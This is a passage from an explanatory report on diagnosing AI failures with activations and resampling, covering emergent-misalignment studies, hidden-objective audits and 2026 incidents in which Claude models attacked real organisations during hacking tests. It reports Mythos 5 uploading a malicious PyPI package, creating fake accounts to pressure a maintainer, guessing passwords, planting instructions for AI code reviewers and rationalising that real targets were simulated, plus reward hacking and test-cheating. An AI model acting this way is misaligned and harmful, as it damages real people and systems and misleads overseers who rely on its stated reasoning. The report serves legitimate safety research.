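It is also unclear which activations the probes read. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so its probe could have scored the activations that Mythos 5 computed during the incident. The other two transcripts came from models with different weights. Anthropic presumably ran these transcripts through the newer models and probed the resulting activations. If so, the scores for these two don't measure the activations of the models that carried out the attacks.

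Leaving out the scores on the instructions may not have removed the instructions' influence on the remaining scores. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it removed the instructions from the model's input or only ignored the scores there. If the model still read the instructions before the actions, its activations during the actions would partly reflect being told that this was an offensive exercise, and the same actions might score lower without them.

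Even the comparison between monitors is rough, because the replay used three transcripts that Anthropic already knew were harmful and included no false positive rates on similar harmless runs. The monitors also screen for different things. The cyber classifiers screen for hacking, auto mode for dangerous actions the user wouldn't want, and the offline monitor mainly for sabotage. A high flag rate on a hacking exercise is a success for the cyber classifiers but is little evidence of how well the other two work.

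A better test would compare the incident transcripts with ordinary capture-the-flag runs by the same models, and check whether a probe's score rises when the model moves from a practice target to a real one. If it does, a probe could help detect this kind of incident during hacking tests, where a general hacking alarm is no use. If it doesn't, testers would do better to rely on network monitoring and a text classifier that is given the exercise's allowed targets.

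## Tracing failures with a known cause in experiments

Researchers have mostly studied how to diagnose a failing model by planting faults themselves, because they can then check a diagnosis against the right answer. OpenAI's researchers found a feature this way that controlled a model's bad behaviour. In most direct comparisons, though, investigators with access to a model's internals did little or no better than investigators who could only talk to it.

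### What shows that a feature is a cause

Suppose an update makes a model give reckless financial advice, and a developer suspects that one feature is responsible. The developer can check three things:

- On the same prompts, the feature is more active in the new model than in the old one.
- The feature is active when the new model gives reckless advice, and less active when it doesn't.
- Strengthening the feature makes the old model reckless, and suppressing it makes the new model careful again.

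A probe can pass the first two checks but fail the third if it detects something that accompanies the failure, such as a breezy tone, rather than the failure itself.

The third check needs a control, because a strong enough push in almost any direction can make a model behave strangely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a comparison with random directions as mandatory. The paper also distinguishes a cause that existed before the bad training from a description derived from a model after it has gone wrong. To show that the cause existed beforehand, researchers have to extract the direction before they train the bad model.

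### The persona feature in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran all three checks on a failure called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about a single subject can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a version trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

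The team created the misaligned models deliberately. They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct ones did not. The team measured misalignment with 44 prompts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to grade the answers for malice or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

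They then looked for the features responsible:

1. They ran the original and retrained models on the 44 prompts and used one sparse autoencoder (SAE) to turn both sets of activations into 2.1 million features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen after the bad training, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each of these directions to the original model's activations and kept the 10 that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
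4. They subtracted the same directions in the misaligned models to see whether the malice decreased.
5. They read the passages that activated each feature most strongly.

The ranking in step 2 makes the search feasible. With one answer per prompt, steering 1,000 features requires generating 44,000 answers, while steering all 2.1 million would require about 92 million.

The feature with the strongest effect, which the team named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. These steering results are strong evidence that the feature is a cause of misalignment. Its rise in activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, but this is weaker evidence because the team had used many of the same models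 to find the feature.

The team thinks GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including bad ones. Making the model more like a bad character is an easy way to fit training data containing bad advice about cars, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

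In incident response, the persona feature would be only part of the diagnosis. It helps explain how training on wrong advice about cars led the model to advise robbing a bank. The underlying cause was the bad training data, which the researchers knew about because they had put it there.

### A warning before the failure

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active at 5% incorrect data, when the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

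The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test too, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. So the feature can respond to problems that a standard test misses.

However, the researchers chose the feature after seeing the failure, and a developer wouldn't have known in advance to watch it. They partly addressed this by repeating the ranking on the training examples alone, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A developer could plausibly have read 100 feature descriptions and become suspicious. But without prompts that elicit the failure, there would have been no bad behaviour to measure in the steering test.

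### Ranking features by their effect

Nine features rose more than the toxic persona feature after the bad training, and none of them was among the final ten. Comparing activations before and after training therefore gives a list of possible causes, and the list may omit a strong cause whose activation changed only slightly.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a different ranking, based on an estimate of how much each feature contributed to a particular reply. Let L be −ln of the probability that the model gives to a bad reply, so that L is larger when the reply is less likely. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how L responds to small changes in the activation. Returning the feature to its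 average level changes L by about:

ΔL ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

If raising the feature by one unit lowers L by 0.2 (g·d = −0.2) and the feature is 3 units above its average, then ΔL ≈ 0.6, and the bad reply would be about 55% as likely without the feature (e^−0.6). If the feature were at its average level, the estimate would be zero, even if the feature could strongly affect the reply. The researchers average this estimate over the prompt and subtract the estimate for a good reply to the same prompt.

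The formula assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant, which it may not, so the researchers still tested the top 100 features by steering with them. They tried the method on one model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, the top 100 included more features that changed the behaviour than did the 100 features whose activity differed most between the models.

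This ranking is useful to responders mainly because it needs only the faulty model, provided that model sometimes answers the same prompt well and sometimes badly. But the same feature, which corresponds to provocative, over-the-top language, ranked first for both faults and had the largest steering effect in both. A responder who found it would have a promising way to influence the model, but would not learn why one model was malicious and the other too agreeable.

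Steering in only one direction can also mislead, because strengthening a protective feature can stop a failure without showing what drives it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a search for features that became less active after the bad training. Strengthening one of them, associated with the model's normal role as an assistant, reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models. But suppressing many of the best of these features in the original model did little to make it malicious. OpenAI interprets them as protecting against misalignment and the persona features as actively driving it.

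### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Wang and colleagues knew what their models were doing wrong before they examined the models' internals. By contrast, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, four teams had to find a model's fault without being told what it was.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reused the experiment with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The planted objective was to please reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer. Some were harmless, such as including chocolate in recipes, but others were not, such as not advising users to see a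 doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide the reason.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original experiment found the objective. Some teams used SAE features to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data. This is encouraging for root-cause analysis, but later work suggests that access to the data may have mattered more than the features.

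In follow-up experiments at Anthropic, AI agents replaced the human teams. They found the objective with an SAE trained on text that included the invented study, but failed with one trained on text that didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first SAE was acting as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. In their own tests, SAE features didn't reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea connecting those habits, which was to please reward models. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, did help agents find the objective without any training data.

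Plain text search worked well when the agent looked in the right place. Agents with only the initial training text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that also had the data from later training did worse, because they expected the fault to come from that data and mostly searched it. Searching the training data is a sensible first step for a developer investigating its own model, since it will usually have that data. Activations could be more useful to outside investigators, who usually won't.

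### The same investigator with and without activations

An investigation that succeeds with features might also have succeeded without them, so a better test is to give the same investigator different tools and compare the results.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two training methods to plant each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, producing 56 versions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a version and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

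With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used only text and had a helper model write many varied prompts. One of these had the model under investigation continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or steered activations helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

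Activation tools made a large difference in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using SAE features, which drew its attention to AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two text tools.

The investigator, Haiku 4.5, also failed to use some useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the clue, so the low success rates partly reflect the investigator's limits.

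Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, ran a more tightly controlled comparison. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model had a hidden rule that used between one and four of them. Some models had learned to explain their rule honestly, some to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining it. The investigator saw ten decisions and had to work out the rule well enough to predict others:

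| Information given to the investigator | No explanation training | Honest explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus RelP, a gradient-based method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Asking the model worked best when it was honest. When the model was dishonest or couldn't explain itself, RelP raised the share of correct predictions by about four to five percentage points. SAE features did not reliably improve predictions in any of the three conditions.

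The researchers also used each tool to score the importance of each fact, then checked what the scores depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in scores from SAE features. The features could show that a model had read the colour of the car without showing whether colour affected its decision. A probe has the same weakness, because it can detect information that the model represents but doesn't use.

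Some of the negative results in *Pando* may come from how the researchers trained the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training had damaged the models' ability to chat and made their written reasoning look unnatural. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. The logit lens, which converts an activation in the middle of the model directly into likely next words, had given no reliable benefit in the original study. After the retraining, it improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. The damage could conceivably have made other tools less effective too, but the link was clearest for the logit lens.

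### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour that arose naturally when open models answered real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short function called randomNum(max, min) and got its range wrong in 26 of 30 replies. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs to a and b without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names had caused it.

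This method, resampling, needs only text. The investigator typically ran 10 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour, at a cost of about $2. The result shows which part of the prompt mattered, but not why training left Gemma so dependent on names.

The researchers then tested whether activations could help an AI agent predict the results of these experiments. The agent read the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. It could also use SAE features, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three improved its predictions on either main model. On Gemma, across various settings, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

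The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but not the connection between them. Of the edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had descriptions from the natural language autoencoder explicitly stating that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. The agent had to guess the connection, and could often do so from the conversation alone.

The test excluded steering because changing the activations would have nearly amounted to running the experiment whose result the agent was predicting. Its results therefore don't count against steering, the method OpenAI used to confirm the persona feature. The test also covered only failures that a simple edit to the prompt can explain. Activations could still help where no such edit exists, for example if a model behaves differently because it represents the situation as a possible test, but its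 output never mentions testing.

### Why a live incident is harder

Faults that researchers plant in a model can be unusually easy to see in its activations. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a word secret. An investigator can look for active concepts that the prompt doesn't mention, and the secret word stands out. When Gemma misread randomNum, the cause was in the prompt along with many other possible causes, so there was no unexpected concept to find.

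Comparing a model before and after training is also easiest when little else has changed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that their retraining was brief and narrow, so the bad behaviour was probably among the biggest changes and the same SAE could describe both models. A normal product update changes many things. Instead of reusing one SAE, researchers can train a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that learns features from both models together, but *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing versions are not sensitive enough to find the subtle changes that narrow training can cause. Some apparent differences may come from the crosscoder itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simulation in which a pattern previously attributed to differences between models appeared with a small crosscoder and disappeared with a larger one with fewer concepts to represent.

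Real failures may also be much rarer. Karvonen and colleagues investigated only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of replies, so 30 replies per experiment were usually enough to see a large change. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, checking for it after each change takes about 3,000 runs, so testing ten possible causes would take about 30,000.

Wrong guesses also do more harm in an incident. The *AuditBench* investigators knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses did no harm if the tenth was right. A responder may not know whether the fault is in the model at all, and the fault continues to affect users while the responder follows a false lead. OpenAI's team could steer 1,000 features and grade the answers before drawing a conclusion, because no users were relying on the misaligned models.

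Responders usually have a transcript of the failure, which gives them an advantage over the *AuditBench* investigators, who had to discover what the model was doing wrong as well as describe it. If re-running the transcript reproduces the failure, responders can start by editing the prompt, then use activations to investigate whatever the edits don't explain.

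## What activations revealed about the 2026 Claude incidents

Anthropic was unusually well placed to investigate the attacks that its Claude models made on real organisations during hacking tests, because it had the full transcripts and could re-run the models and read their activations. The activations gave weak signs that Claude Mythos 5 doubted its own statements about where it was. Anthropic learned most of what it knows about why the model acted as it did by reading the text the model wrote and re-running it on edited transcripts.

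### The PyPI attack and the question of belief

Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company's network. By its 30th action it had found credentials that connected it to the real internet. It then read that one of the company's users regularly installed a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. Mythos 5 decided to register the name, upload malicious code under it, and wait for the user's computer to install it.

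Mythos 5 needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It took hundreds of actions, trying email providers and looking for a phone number and cryptocurrency to buy one, before it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Anthropic believes the 15 systems that installed the package all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

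In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly called all of this a simulation. At one point it wrote that PyPI's bot protection looked like the real internet. In the next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, but that it was fairly confident this PyPI was fake.

In July, Anthropic largely took Claude's statements about its beliefs at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic withdrew this account in its September assessment, conceding that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

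The right fix depends on the answer. If Mythos 5 was honestly mistaken, clearer information about its surroundings might have stopped it. If it reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion, the problem lies in its training. If it knew the internet was real while writing that it wasn't, any monitor that relies on its chain of thought is reading a false account.

### The same evidence in and out of context

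Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed each tool output from the incident to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the history, and asked whether the output came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In its chain of thought during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in 27%.

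This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5, because the prompt had told it that it had no internet access, and a careful reader would give that some weight. Suppose the prompt makes the reader 99% sure that everything is simulated, and each output is four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Then after k outputs:

odds that the internet is real = (1/99) × 4ᵏ

The probability is 39% after three outputs and 91% after five, and the run had 1,881 actions. If each output counts as separate evidence, then the prompt can't explain much of the gap. But the outputs may not be separate evidence, because an elaborate enough replica of the internet would explain many of them at once. Mythos 5 favoured that explanation but never tested it systematically.

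The internal research model, which broke into another organisation's system in a separate incident, did run tests. It spent about 50,000 tokens on the question but still concluded that it was in a sealed replica. In its chain of thought, it interpreted 31% of the evidence from this period as real, compared with 66% for a fresh copy of the model, so its interpretation was also skewed, though less severely.

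Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the PyPI plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, even though the model had seen more of the real internet by then. When the question came as a note that operators supposedly wouldn't read, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers, compared with 13% otherwise.

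When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it took the admission back and insisted that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled down its actions. Contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of a belief, but the text alone doesn't show which, if any, was honest.

### Putting activations into words

Anthropic looked for that answer in the activations with two tools. One is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ:

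h → description → ĥ

Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ as close to h as possible. Because the description is the only link between them, the verbaliser has to put information about the activation into words. If the activation encodes a payment page, a description that mentions one should help the reconstructor more than a description about cooking.

Training doesn't reward the description for being true. It doesn't penalise a false detail that the reconstructor ignores, and the verbaliser can leave out a fact that matters for behaviour if it barely changes the activation. NLAs sometimes confabulate, but they can also be right about things a model never writes down. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and they backed up these findings with other methods.

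The template lens, or T-lens, is simpler. For each word, it takes the activations that come just before that word in a body of text and averages them to make a template. It then measures how strongly a new activation resembles the template:

template for "perhaps" = average activation just before "perhaps"

score for "perhaps" = similarity between h and that template

If activations had only two numbers and were scored by cosine similarity, an activation of (3, 1) would score 0.95 against a "perhaps" template of (1, 0) and 0.32 against a "definitely" template of (0, 1). Even if the model wrote neither word, its activation would look like one that usually comes before "perhaps".

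The T-lens is limited because it gives one word at a time, without showing what the word is about. The score for "perhaps" would look the same whether the model was unsure that the internet was simulated or unsure that its next command would work. Anthropic therefore treats a concept as meaningfully supported when both tools point to it, and even then finds the results hard to interpret.

### Signs of unspoken doubt

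In the sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, T-lens scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model wrote no hedging words in those sentences, so the scores weren't simply reflecting its text. But the effect is small. If the control is a good match, about 70% of the elevated positions would have been elevated anyway.

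The NLA gave a similar hint. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the NLA's description indicated that something was real. Anthropic excluded cases where the surrounding text contained the word "real" or questioned the simulation, because the NLA could have been paraphrasing that text. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page for Stripe, a payments company, while the NLA's description referred to a real Stripe page that had just loaded.

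This result lacks a comparison with runs in which the internet really was simulated. If the NLA described things as real in 15% of those runs, the 19% would be very weak evidence. "Real" is also ambiguous, since a "real" checkout page may just be one that works rather than an error message.

On this question, an NLA's description may also reflect the verbaliser's own classification rather than the model's. The verbaliser starts out as a copy of the model it describes, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 classified most of these tool outputs as real. If an activation encodes a Stripe page with a payment button, the verbaliser might add "real" because it would classify such a page that way itself, even if the model did not.

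### Signs of rationalisation

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 was inventing reasons for something it was going to do anyway. It applied the NLA to 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. The NLA's descriptions vary between attempts, so Anthropic generated them five times for each answer. In 103 answers (4%), at least three of the five attempts described rationalisation at ten or more tokens, which Anthropic counted as a stable signal.

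The repetition screens out some flukes, but how many depends on how common they are. If a spurious signal appears independently in a share q of attempts, the chance of getting at least three in five is:

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

At q = 10% this is 0.9%, well below what Anthropic found. At q = 18% it is about 4%, enough to account for the whole result. If the NLA consistently misreads a certain kind of answer, repeating the reading five times doesn't help.

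Anthropic points out that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may have a more innocent reading, as an accurate summary of the text with no hidden information. In these answers the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, and it probably would have continued its work afterwards.

Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model said no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Ten of the 210 had a stable rationalisation signal. As a control, Anthropic checked the responses where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable signal.

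The absence of a rationalisation signal in responses that stop is encouraging, but it only rules out an NLA that describes everything as rationalisation. Those responses contain no argument for continuing, so the NLA could still be describing any such argument as rationalisation, even a sound one. A better control would use responses that correctly argue that a simulated target is simulated. The size of the control also matters because the signal is rare. If the normal rate is 10 in 210, Anthropic would need at least 62 responses without a signal before the chance of seeing none by luck fell below 5%.

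In the internal research model's original transcript, the NLA picked up a consistent signal at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real and was still finding reasons to continue. Anthropic found no other internal evidence that this model hid doubts or privately treated its environment as real.

### Whether the stated belief mattered

Resampling approaches the problem from a different side. Anthropic could edit the transcript to change what Mythos 5 said about its surroundings, then see whether its actions changed as well:

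| Edit to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Signs that the internet is real, just before it committed to the PyPI plan | Said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but acted outside its test environment about as often as before (45%) |
| A line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to do it |
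| A reminder of the task's scope as the latest message | Stopped immediately in 90% of runs |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

The first row is the most informative result in the investigation. Mythos 5's statements about reality changed a lot while its behaviour hardly changed, so the belief it professed can't have done much to sustain the attack. The second row qualifies this conclusion, since certainty did stop the original plan. Together, the two rows indicate that the model continued unless the evidence was conclusive.

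The last two rows suggest that momentum was part of the cause, since a few turns of the model's own activity weakened the effect of a direct instruction. However, the experiments have a built-in bias. The replayed transcripts already contained earlier steps in the attack, and a model may continue a pattern it wouldn't have started.

The same method produced different results for the other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely. The internal research model originally stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but it backed off in only 5.5% of runs when Anthropic replayed that moment. It always backed off when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never did when Anthropic began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. So what this model wrote about reality did affect its actions. When given a command for ending a task it could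 no longer complete, the model quit within four turns of losing its original target in every run.

Claude Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was a real company, but it assumed without checking that it had permission. Adding a domain registration record that showed the business was several years old made no difference, and the model still engaged with the target in about two thirds of runs. A banner saying that access wasn't permitted cut this to about 23%, and nearly all of that was only reading data. A firmer note in the user's message cut engagement to zero.

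The three attacks therefore had different immediate causes, though they looked similar, and Anthropic distinguished the causes by editing text. The diagnosis for Opus 4.7 is arguably the clearest of the three, even though Anthropic reports no activation results for that model.

### Why Anthropic trusted the text more

Anthropic calls the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive. Of its four methods, Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of resampling and interpretability, which are sensitive to technical choices and leave more room for interpretation.

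For finding causes, the resampling results look stronger than anything the model said about itself. The investigation was about whether the model's statements were honest, and neither resampling nor activations depend on the model reporting its reasons truthfully. Anthropic also has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as the resampling results, than in absolute rates. This is because a language model graded most of the outputs, and a badly calibrated grader affects both sides of a comparison equally.

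Unlike the resampling results, the activation results don't include a causal test. Anthropic reports no experiment that changed the activations, for example by strengthening a direction for "this is real" just before the upload, to see whether Mythos 5 would stop. Without such an experiment, even a perfectly accurate NLA can't show that the model's doubts influenced what it did.

Activations could become more useful to investigators relative to a model's text, because models may write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2, a later model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

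### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for the origin of this reasoning in Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. It didn't find a single root cause.

Anthropic first tested its models on 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and another model graded the severity of the bias from 1 to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, which was worse than its immediate predecessor, Mythos Preview (about 2.4), but better than most older models (roughly 4.5 to 5.9). The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both averaged below 2. Mythos 5's score was unremarkable, which suggests that the test misses some of what made the incident so serious.

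Anthropic then used classifiers to search the training records. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2.0% of its late ones. In the most common form, the model decided that it could break a rule because the tests wouldn't check. If training had directly rewarded this kind of reasoning, it should have become more frequent rather than less.

The excuse from the incident also appeared in about 0.025% of episodes, mostly in tasks on mock websites where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. In one, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox, which was true. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. This is a plausible explanation for why Mythos 5 so readily concluded that it was in a simulation,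 but the excuse became less common as training went on, so it's hard to say how much these tasks contributed.

Another possible cause is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing the task properly. Anthropic had trained a version of Opus 4.8 to do this for a separate study. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models ever did. Learning to exploit flawed tasks can evidently lead to much more serious misbehaviour. But Mythos 5 was one of the eight production models, so the result doesn't explain its conduct.

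The strongest lead was Anthropic's removal of a few alignment environments from the training of Mythos 5. These are practice tasks that teach a model to respect limits, for instance by making the task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version with the environments and another without them, and the second was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic suspected the environments of making the model lazy, its staff found the second version much more usable, and the difference in alignment tests was within the normal variation between training runs. It released the second version and now considers removing the environments a mistake.

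To test the effect of alignment environments, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from the middle of training, where the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2. The branch that became Mythos 5 ended at about 4.1, and a branch with more alignment environments ended at about 2.8. Because both branches started from the same checkpoint, this is fairly good evidence that training in these environments reduces biased reasoning, at least in simulated tests. It's weaker evidence that removing them caused the problem, since adding them could reduce biased reasoning that had another cause. Anthropic claims only that removing the environments likely contributed.

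All of this work used graded tests and transcript classifiers. There was no reported use of activations, so the search didn't link any internal feature of Mythos 5 to a particular part of its training.

### The attack on an open-source maintainer

The question of belief came up again with the attack AISI discovered in July, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The model also created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code, and referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

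*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) presents AISI's own analysis, which relies on written reasoning, direct questions and re-runs. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the situation.

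With about four of AISI's additions to a summary of earlier work, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, counting preparations as well as completed actions. When the summary also had a "DO NOT ATTACK" section, it continued in 3 of 25. Anthropic had found that one unambiguous line stopped the original PyPI plan. Placement may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic's line was in the latest tool output and AISI's additions were in the summary.

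The AISI team also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that let the attack proceed, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in motivated reasoning. They acknowledge that their evidence comes largely from the model's own words, which they have no clear way to verify.

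Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the 9 of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic rated one of these, the attack on the maintainer, about as serious as the PyPI incident. In six of the other eight runs, the model repeatedly guessed the password of the evaluation computer, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers. These findings are about behaviour, but Lindsey cites the assessment as an example of investigations that Anthropic's interpretability team invested heavily in. This suggests that activations had some role, without establishing that they added anything to the diagnosis.

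UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the two groups shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked. Their agreement about Mythos 5 is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had no contact.

Anthropic and AISI differ on why newer Claude models behave better. In AISI's simulated tests, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to better alignment training. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested, which they mentioned in their reasoning much more often than Mythos 5 did.

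Activations could help here, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. An AI investigator with interpretability tools now reviews the transcripts of Anthropic's pre-release audits. A second model gives a high score only if the internal readouts connect awareness of being tested to something the audited model does. By this measure, awareness shaped behaviour in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

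METR, the independent evaluator, is reviewing both sets of incidents, but neither Anthropic's September assessment nor AISI's report includes any findings from METR. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic has published the PyPI transcript, so anyone can check Anthropic's reading of it. Checking the NLA and T-lens results would require access to Mythos 5's activations, which only Anthropic can provide.

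## Fixing a failure and checking the fix

Users need a failure dealt with sooner than an investigation as long as Anthropic's would allow, so the first repair is usually to the monitor. A better monitor can stop the failure from reaching anyone, but the model will still produce it, and it will get through whenever the monitor misses it. Changing the model can remove the tendency to fail, though that takes longer and may break something else.

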